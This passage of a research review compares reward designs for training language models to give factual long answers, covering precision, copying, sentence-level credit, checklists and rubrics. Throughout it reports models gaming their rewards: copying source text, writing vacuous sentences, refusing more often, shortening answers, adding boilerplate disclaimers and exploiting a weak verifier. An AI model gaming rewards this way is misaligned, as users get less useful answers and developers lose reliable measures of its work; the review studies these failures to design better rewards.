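| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 |

The results on biographies resemble Tong Chen's. The answers became much shorter without losing many true facts, and Qwen3-4B's answers gained some. On LongFact, both models lost more than a quarter of their supported claims. Qwen3-4B lost a net of about eight claims per answer, six of them true.

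The models' initial accuracy probably explains the difference. Cutting a mostly false answer in half can remove mainly false claims, but any large cut to an answer that is 90% true has to remove true ones. Tong Chen's claim counts come only from biographies, where the original model was wrong most of the time, so they may overstate how well an all-or-nothing reward works on answers that were already accurate.

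Some of the improvement on biographies came from declining to answer. Wang and colleagues report that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of biography requests. Part of the training had explicitly rewarded refusals on short questions, and this behavior carried over to biographies. Their test counts an answer without claims as fully correct, so refusals probably account for much of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%.

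Wang and colleagues call the short answers reward hacking and tried two other remedies. The first gave the model extra reward if a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second gave extra reward equal to the ratio of the new answer's claim count to the original's, up to 1. The answers became longer, but this variant had the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-form tests. That isn't surprising, because the ratio counted false claims as well as true ones.

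Wang and colleagues also compared the all-or-nothing reward with ordinary precision. Precision gave slightly better claim-level accuracy but little advantage in the share of fully correct answers, and they thought the difference too small to discuss at length. These results may differ from Tong Chen's because of what each group measured, since Wang and colleagues did not test whether the answers were relevant or whether a judge preferred them.

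### A comparison by a third group

*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, tested both rewards on the same five models. Its version of the VeriScore reward includes terms for detail and relevance, so this is closer to a comparison of the two full methods. The researchers were also promoting their own method, Calibration-Aware Generation (CAG), and may have tuned the other two less carefully.

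In CAG, VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's chain of thought, and a step is labeled "reliable" if enough of its claims are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model learns to imitate the labeled steps and the rewritten answer. When it answers a question after this training, it labels its own steps as it writes them and leaves the doubtful material out of the answer. Smaller models go through a further stage that trains them to match a larger model trained in the same way.

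The table gives average precision and F1@K over five sets of questions, in percent. The figures for CAG are from before the additional stage.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 60.6 | 55.5 / 59.9 | 54.9 / 59.7 | 64.1 / 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 65.6 | 60.3 / 65.2 | 62.7 / 65.8 | 70.8 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 67.5 | 64.9 / 69.2 | 63.8 / 68.5 | 72.5 / 73.1 |
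| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 55.8 | 54.4 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 60.1 | 65.3 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 61.5 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 62.6 / 68.1 | 70.4 / 71.8 |

F1 differed by less than 0.7 points between the two rewards for every model. Precision differed noticeably only for Qwen3-8B, and almost all of that gap came from one set of difficult prompts. On those prompts, Binary RAR's precision was 10.7 points higher and its recall 11.2 points lower, so the model gained precision mostly by losing recall.

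Neither reward improved precision by more than 2.4 points over the original model, whereas the two methods had gained 23 and 24 points in their own papers. The new runs used different training questions and a different verifier, and the description of the two baselines gives no values for λ, μ or β. Tong Chen's group found that results are sensitive to β, so an unsuitable setting could explain a weak result. The figures are therefore only mild evidence against the original claims, but they show that another group can apply the formulas without getting similar gains.

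With the VeriScore reward, whose detail term should raise recall, Llama-3.1-8B's average recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. It rose almost identically, to 81.0%, with Binary RAR, which has no detail term and made answers shorter in the original study. Such similar gains under such different rewards suggest that something else in the training caused them.

CAG raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points over the original models and lowered the Qwen models' recall by one to six points. Unlike a precision reward, the training answers can't push a model towards easier topics, because GPT-5 was only allowed to remove or soften material. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, 96% contained nothing beyond the original answer and reasoning. The remaining risk is that the model leaves out too much. CAG training shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63%, and recall may understate what they lost because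 it ignores supported claims beyond K.

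## Copying when answers are written from supplied documents

In most of the online training described so far, the model answered from memory and only the verifier could consult documents. Search assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. A common reward in this setting is the share of the answer's sentences that a verifier accepts as supported by the passages. A model can then score highly by copying sentences from a passage, because the passage supports them even if they don't answer the question.

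### Earlier evidence from summaries and search engines

Researchers working on summarisation noticed the problem first. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether methods for making summaries more faithful to their sources simply made them copy more. They sorted news headlines by the share of each headline's words that also appeared in the article, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of BART, an older text-generation model, on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most overlap took 87% of its words from the article, and human raters judged its headlines faithful 89% of the time. For the quarter with the least overlap, the figures were 50% and 72%.

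These four models show how much copying alone can raise faithfulness. Two published methods scored three to four points higher on faithfulness than an ordinary model, but no higher than the four models would with the same amount of copying. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from copying, but their headline results only partly support this. The better method raised the share of copied words by 3.4 points, which corresponds to less than one point of faithfulness on their own curve, yet its faithfulness rose by 3.8 points.

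Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much a single trained model copied by rewarding or penalising long copied fragments during generation. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, human annotators judged 94.8% of summaries factual with the most copying and 76.7% with the least. But a model trained on BBC articles was much less accurate than the CNN model even when both copied the same amount, so copying explains only some of the differences between systems.

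Copying can also make search engines' answers less useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four commercial systems on 1,450 queries each. Annotators judged whether each citation supported its sentence (citation precision) and rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. The last column shows how closely the sentences matched the cited text, measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score.

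| System | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Of the four systems tested, Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the least useful answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and usefulness, and of 0.80 between citation precision and the answers' overlap with their sources. They suggest that copying raises precision and lowers usefulness. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four systems, and the correlation between overlap and precision is negative without Bing Chat.

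Later audits show that citations remain unreliable, but they don't settle whether newer assistants copy. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), readers considered Google Gemini's answers useful, although its citations fully supported only 15.0% of the sentences. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites tests by Columbia University's Tow Center and counts 146 confident errors in ChatGPT Search's 200 attempts to identify the source of a quotation. *DeepTRACE* (2025) covers search engines and "deep research" systems, which produce longer reports, and puts citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. Its main findings concern one-sided answers, unsupported statements and sources that are listed but never cited. None of these audits shows how developers trained the systems, so they can't show that a reward caused the faults.

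### Why the reward favours copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the reward directly. The paper defines a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear word for word in the passages. It defines every other sentence as authored, meaning the model wrote it in its own words.

Suppose an answer has n sentences and a share ρ of them are copied. If the verifier accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, it accepts nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a sentences in total. Dividing by n gives the reward:

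> R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the verifier accepts copied sentences more often than the model's own, the model can raise R by copying more, even if its own sentences become no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues measured both rates before training, using Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The verifier rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones, so s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958. The average reward would rise from 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences to 0.903 for a half-copied answer and 0.958 for a fully copied one. In a ten-sentence answer, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one adds about 0.011. This version of GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so even this small gain can produce a large update if the answers to a question otherwise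 score about the same.

A more accurate verifier wouldn't remove this incentive, because copied sentences are usually correct, like the trivial claims that CORE filters out. In a separate collection of answers labelled by people, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of authored ones.

### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase R. The table shows the results on ASQA. Copy share is the percentage of words that are in copied passages of five or more words. Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's response.

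| Training | Reward (%) | Copy share (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers became much less useful. They shrank by four fifths and contained far fewer of the expected facts. By the end of training, 81% of the answers had no sentence that the model had written itself.

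Copying explains only part of the increase in reward. At the original acceptance rates, even a fully copied answer would score only about 96%. The model must also have learned to choose safer sentences, and in a 14-word answer it had few chances to make a mistake.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues also combined it with a copy penalty, which subtracts 0.071 times the copy share from this model's reward. This reduced copying sharply, but the model declined almost two thirds of the questions. A statement that the passages don't contain the answer copies nothing, so it avoids the copy penalty. The verifier must also have accepted most of these refusals as supported, because the overall figure of 92.0% requires them to have earned about 88% of the full reward on average, even if every other answer earned all of it.

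These results vary considerably between models. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the KL penalty alone raised refusals on ASQA to 27.7%, and adding the copy penalty made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the copy penalty mainly shortened answers, from 24 words to 14. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 64.5% figure is better evidence that a copy penalty can fail badly than of how often it will.

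With plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write sentences with almost no substance, such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, although the same reward led another model to copy. Llama's sentences earned an average reward of 99.8%, but exact match fell to 0.5%.

DPO also increased the share of words that the model copied, from 38.8% to 53.4%. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers copied nearly equal amounts, the trained model still copied 44.9% of its words, so the increase does not seem to come only from chosen answers that copied more.

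### Crediting sentences the model wrote itself

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that word. Copied sentences in a high-scoring answer therefore become more likely too. Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens in answers written before training. Excluding sentences that GRPO wouldn't change, it would encourage 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported, informative sentences the model wrote itself.

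Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence must pass three tests to receive any credit:

- Less than half of it is copied.
- The verifier doesn't accept it when given only the question. This removes vacuous sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.
- The verifier accepts it when given the passages.

The amount of credit depends on p, the verifier's estimate of the probability that the passages support the sentence. With the threshold of 0.5 that Pham and colleagues use, the formula simplifies to

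> credit = max(0, 1 + log₂ p)

A sentence with p = 0.5 gets nothing, one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85, and one with p = 1 gets full credit. The algorithm then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and calculates each sentence's advantage:

> advantage = (credit − average credit) / standard deviation of the credits

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training otherwise works like GRPO with a KL penalty.

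Suppose the question is "What did Marie Curie discover?" and the passage reads, "Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of polonium in July 1898 and of radium in December 1898." The model writes two answers of three sentences each. Assume the verifier gives p = 0.9 to the authored sentences that pass all three tests.

| Sentence | Type | Advantage, GRPO | Credit | Advantage, ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
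| **Answer 1** | | | | |
| Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of polonium in July 1898. | copied | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Marie Curie made a discovery. | vacuous | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| By the end of 1898, the Curies had also reported radium. | authored, supported | +1 | 0.85 | +1 |
| **Answer 2** | | | | |
| The Curies reported polonium in the summer of 1898. | authored, supported | −1 | 0.85 | +1 |
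| The Curies reported radium after polonium. | authored, supported | −1 | 0.85 | +1 |
| The Curies also discovered uranium. | unsupported | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The passage supports every sentence in Answer 1, so Answer 1 gets a reward of 1. Answer 2 gets 2/3 because the passage doesn't support its claim about uranium. GRPO therefore encourages everything in Answer 1, including the copied and vacuous sentences, and discourages everything in Answer 2. ASC encourages the three informative sentences that the model wrote itself, whichever answer they are in.

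A sentence that fails any of the tests always gets the lowest advantage in the group, and that advantage is negative if at least one other sentence earns credit. This guarantee doesn't limit how many sentences the model writes or ensure that they are relevant.

### Results with Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters on two sets of questions and tested them on those two and three others. Across the 20 combinations of model and test set, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. The models that judged these results played no part in training. The error rate also fell by 38% on the three sets not used in training, so the models hadn't just adapted to the training questions.

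The table shows averages over all five test sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward compares sentences the way ASC does, but gives full credit to every supported sentence, even if it is copied or vacuous.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Words | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
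| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

Other training methods also reduced errors, by a median of 31% to 36% across all the models. ASC differs mainly in how much the model still writes. Copying increased slightly with the sentence reward, so scoring sentences separately isn't enough. Removing only the copy test from ASC also raised copying again, to 33.3%. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

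The 46% increase overstates how much information the answers gained. If a model rewords a sentence it would previously have copied, the number of authored sentences rises even though the reader learns nothing new. Qwen3.5-9B's supported authored sentences increased by 40%, while its answers grew by only 12%. On average, the four models covered 45.0% of the points in the reference answers before the increase and only 46.8% after it.

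The error rate has a similar weakness because it excludes copied sentences. But when Pham and colleagues checked whole answers, including copied text, the share of unsupported sentences fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, so ASC did more than move errors from one category to another.

Two human annotators checked sentences from Llama-3.1-8B before and after ASC training, without knowing which version had written each one. They checked one authored sentence from each version for each of 250 questions that ask for a simple explanation. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC model's. This is a reduction of about a quarter, smaller than the 38% that the automatic judge found for the same model and question set. The human check confirms that accuracy improved, but the automatic figures may overstate the improvement.

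Overall, the answers hardly became more appealing. The ASC answers had win rates of 51.0% and 49.1% against the originals under two judge models, counting a tie as half a win. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and called the rest ties, but that difference could be due to chance. ASC did better against GRPO with a KL penalty, where the annotators preferred the ASC answer in 28 pairs and the alternative in 14.

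### What the three tests miss

ASC doesn't check relevance, so it gives credit to filler as long as the model writes it in its own words. In one published example, the question is what tax rate applies to lottery winnings in California. The ASC model writes that the state doesn't tax its own lottery and describes the federal withholding rates. It then adds that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

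The copy test can also reject a good short answer. When asked what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, two of the comparison models replied "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." Pham and colleagues count this sentence as copied, apparently because its first five words also appear in a passage about the board game. The ASC model instead wrote three sentences about the author's aims and the reviews of the television show.

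However, a close paraphrase passes the copy test if it breaks up the five-word matches, so a model could learn to change every fourth or fifth word. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations, so the models don't seem to have learned to do this in these runs.

Refusals are a more serious problem. A refusal earns no credit if the verifier rejects it or marks it as vacuous, so training discourages refusals even when the passages don't contain the answer. When the original models refused, the judge found that the passages didn't answer the question in 85.4% of cases. The ASC models answered most of these questions anyway, but the judge tended to prefer the original refusals, giving ASC a win rate of only 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals, but haven't tested this.

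### When readers want the original wording

Copying is sometimes useful. A lawyer may need the exact words of a statute, and a patient may trust a quotation from a medical site more than a model's paraphrase. Pham and colleagues cite another group that trains models to copy more to reduce hallucinations.

To measure what readers gain from quotations, Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions almost entirely in word-for-word quotes, with citations, and then rewrite the answers more freely. Rewording the quotes was enough to increase the time people needed to check a sentence against its source by more than 40%. They also surveyed 200 people and found that users preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions.

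However, readers found the freer answers more useful, especially when the model could leave out irrelevant details and draw conclusions. For a question about how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer joins nine extracts, including instructions for using a test strip, while the condensed version is four sentences long. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in Bing Chat, where copied text was accurate but often irrelevant.

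The quotations in this experiment also had quotation marks and citations, so readers could see which words came from a source. The copying that Pham and colleagues observed was unmarked, even though the prompt told the model to answer in its own words. Their copy test makes no exception for text in quotation marks, so ASC would discourage marked quotations too.

Pham and colleagues suggest that developers who want verbatim quotation can use the ordinary support reward. In their own results, that reward made Qwen3.5-9B copy more, but it also cut the answers to 14 words and removed many of the facts that the questions asked for. A developer who wants useful quotations would also need to reward the model for choosing passages that answer the question.

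## Rewards that also count missing content

Developers can reward coverage as well as support if they have a list of what the text should contain. Such a list is easy to make for some tasks.

### Clinical notes written from a recorded dialogue

After a visit, a doctor writes a note with the patient's complaints, the findings, the diagnosis and the plan. If there is a transcript of the visit, the facts for the note are in it. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used such transcripts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. Before training, GPT-4o extracted a list of reference claims from each transcript. The model then wrote three notes per transcript, and GPT-4o extracted the claims in each note and checked them in both directions:

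> precision = share of the note's claims that the transcript supports
>
> recall = share of the reference claims that the note contains
>
> reward = 10 · (2 · precision · recall) / (precision + recall)

The formula resembles F1@K, but recall here counts only particular facts, so other supported claims don't raise it. Suppose a transcript yields 20 reference claims, and a note states 10 of them and nothing else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the reward is 6.7. If the model adds five more reference claims and one false claim, precision falls to 0.94, recall rises to 0.75 and the reward rises to 8.3. A reward for precision alone would favour the shorter note.

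The table shows the results in percent. ACI-Bench is a set of medical dialogues that played no part in training.

| Test set | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out dialogues | Before training | 84.4 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Held-out dialogues | After training | 89.9 | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| ACI-Bench | Before training | 88.6 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
| ACI-Bench | After training | 90.8 | 69.7 | 78.8 |

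Precision and recall rose together on both sets. The original notes left out about a third of the reference claims, and the model could find those claims in the transcript instead of guessing. Factuality and completeness also mostly rose together in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the model had passages to draw on.

The same scoring tool supplied both the reward and the test results, so some of the gain could come from writing that suits the tool. As a separate check, Jhaveri and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the two models' notes for ACI-Bench. It preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and unsupported statements in them. According to the abstract, GPT-5 also preferred them for factuality, but in the detailed results the two models are almost equal on that.

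Jhaveri and colleagues also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 was below 0.6. This version reached nearly the same scores after two passes through the data as the ordinary version did after three. They credit the threshold with speeding up training, but the published tables don't include the ordinary version after two passes, so it may have been just as good by then.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

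When a model answers from memory, there is no transcript to supply the checklist. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build one from the model's own knowledge, using a method called KLCF. The base model answers each question eight times. Software then extracts the claims, looks up ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and keeps the claims that the passages support. After duplicates and unimportant items are removed, the checklist for a 14-billion-parameter model has 11 facts on average.

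During training, a checking model compares each answer with the checklist and labels every fact as consistent, contradictory or missing. A separate truthfulness model, which Li and colleagues trained on the verified true and false claims, scores each claim in the answer from 0 to 1 without a search. The main terms of the reward are:

> recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)
>
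> precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)
>
> truthfulness = average score of the answer's claims
>
> reward = κ · recall + γ · precision + μ · truthfulness, where κ + γ + μ = 1

If an answer gets six of 11 facts right, gets two wrong and omits three, its recall is 0.55 and its precision is 0.75. The truthfulness term covers claims that aren't on the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and penalise excessive length.

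Li and colleagues varied the three weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows percentages for LongFact and for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

| Weights (κ, γ, μ) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
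| Base model | 43.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 49.0 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9 | 43.4 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |

Training with only the truthfulness term produced the highest precision, but LongWiki recall fell by almost half and GPT-4.1 usually preferred the base model. The listed training settings include no KL penalty, so little else kept the model from giving less detail.

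In Li and colleagues' results, raising μ, the weight on truthfulness, from 0 to 1/3 improved both precision and recall on both test sets. Recall fell sharply only when the recall term was removed entirely. These results only partly fit the steady trade-off they describe, in which more weight on truthfulness always raises precision and lowers recall.

The test scores don't measure whether the answers contained the right facts, because recall here is the capped claim count from F1@K. A much simpler reward, FActScore plus the number of claims, did almost as well as KLCF on LongFact when training started from a reasoning model. It reached 75.7% precision and 65.2% recall, compared with 78.3% and 66.8% for KLCF. KLCF had a clearer advantage in win rate (79.3% against 70.3%) and in F1 on LongWiki (65.1% against 61.0%).

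A checklist made this way also can't include anything the base model doesn't know. If none of the eight answers mentions the Victorian engineer's most important bridge, a new answer can omit it and still get a full recall score. Li and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice, since they want the model to express what it knows. KLCF can therefore stop a model from withholding reliable facts, but it doesn't measure how fully an answer covers the question.

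### Rubrics written for each question

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a rubric for each question. Answers had become shorter under their earlier all-or-nothing reward.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric from the question and, if there is one, a reference document. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the two rubrics, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. Each point is marked required or optional, and a point is required in the merged rubric if either original rubric marked it required.

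A judge model then labels every sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and every rubric point as covered or missing. Grounding, G, is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and 0 otherwise. Coverage, C, puts required points first:

> if any required point is missing: C = 0.8 · (required points covered / all required points)
>
> if none is missing: C = 0.8 + 0.2 · (optional points covered / all optional points)

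With ten required and five optional points, an answer that covers eight required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while an answer that covers all ten required points and no optional ones scores 0.8.

Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. F is the number of supported sentences, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Formula |
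|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Detail and relevance | G + 0.1 · log(1 + F) + 0.1 · W |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5 · G + 0.5 · C |
| Soft combination | 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W |
| Rubric only | C |

Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came with documents, and the other half were real user requests without documents. The results below are averages over four test sets: questions about supplied documents, LongFact, and biographies written with and without the person's Wikipedia article.

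| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
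| Soft combination | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Training on grounding alone almost doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage by about a quarter. Training on the rubric alone produced the highest coverage but left very few answers fully supported. The soft combination improved both measures over the starting model.

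Adding the rubric to the grounding reward lowered DeepSeek's grounding only slightly, from 0.512 to 0.499, and nearly tripled its coverage. Most of the coverage that DeepSeek lost under the grounding-only reward was therefore avoidable. In early grounding-only runs, its answers had shrunk sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short answers. Without that penalty, the grounding-only coverage of 0.163 would probably have been even lower.

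One test set distorts the averages for Qwen. On biographies written from memory, the starting model's coverage was 0.39, and all five trained versions fell to about 0.04, including the one trained only on coverage. Such similar drops under such different rewards probably have another cause. Leaving out that set changes Qwen's averages as follows:

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.252 | 0.483 |
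| Grounding only | 0.548 | 0.433 |
| Detail and relevance | 0.409 | 0.545 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.344 | 0.628 |
| Soft combination | 0.364 | 0.653 |
| Rubric only | 0.129 | 0.712 |

The order of the rewards stays the same, but the rubric rewards look considerably better.

### Why more claims didn't bring back the missing ones

The detail-and-relevance reward adapts one that Xilun Chen and colleagues designed. With it, Qwen's answers had more claims than the starting model's but slightly lower coverage on the four-set average. Wang and colleagues conclude that general terms for detail and relevance reward longer supported answers without identifying missing content. That conclusion is too strong for the other three sets, where coverage rose from 0.483 to 0.545, but this was still well below the soft combination's 0.653.

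The formula probably explains this. The detail term is the same for any supported sentence, whether or not the question requires it, and the relevance term is a single score for the whole answer. Both terms are also small compared with G. Going from 12 to 20 supported sentences adds only 0.048 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence lowers it by 1. The eight extra sentences therefore raise the expected reward only if they reduce the chance of a fully supported answer by less than about five percentage points. Safe background facts usually meet that condition, but the specific facts that a rubric requires often don't.

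DeepSeek's answers stayed short, with 8.9 claims under this reward and 8.6 under grounding alone, compared with 19.4 before training. None of these results directly tests Xilun Chen's method, which uses precision instead of the all-or-nothing G and so penalises an extra error much less.

### Losses on other tasks

Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that the training prompts were not meant to cover. CL-bench tests whether a model can solve problems using new information in the prompt, and scores the solutions with checklists. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each model's text with text from a fixed open model. Both columns are percentages.

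| Reward | Qwen: CL-bench | Qwen: writing | DeepSeek: CL-bench | DeepSeek: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.6 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Grounding only | 9.0 | 10.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Detail and relevance | 13.1 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Grounding and rubric | 13.5 | 18.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Soft combination | 13.6 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Rubric only | 15.9 | 37.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

With grounding as the only reward, Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell by about half, and DeepSeek solved about a quarter as many CL-bench tasks as before. Evidently, the tendency to say less carried over to tasks where it doesn't help. Of the rewards with a grounding term, only the soft combination improved on the starting model in all four columns.

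Some of the rubric rewards' gains on CL-bench may come from practice at satisfying checklists. This doesn't explain the creative-writing results, but stories contain few factual claims, so those results can't show whether rubric training makes factual answers worse.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should add grounding and coverage together rather than multiply them, because with multiplication one unsupported sentence would erase all credit for coverage. The reasoning is plausible, but none of the five rewards in their results multiplies the two.

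### When the model optimises the checklist

A model can also exploit a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had a model-written rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier judged the answer to meet.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated verifier errors from faults in the rubric. To find verifier errors, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

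With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. The weak verifier often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, merely implied the point or mentioned its general topic. With the strong verifier, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem, since versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much.

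To find faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model with the medical model trained under the strong verifier. Given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
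|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for "absence" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for criteria that require a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet those by adding the same advice to every answer.

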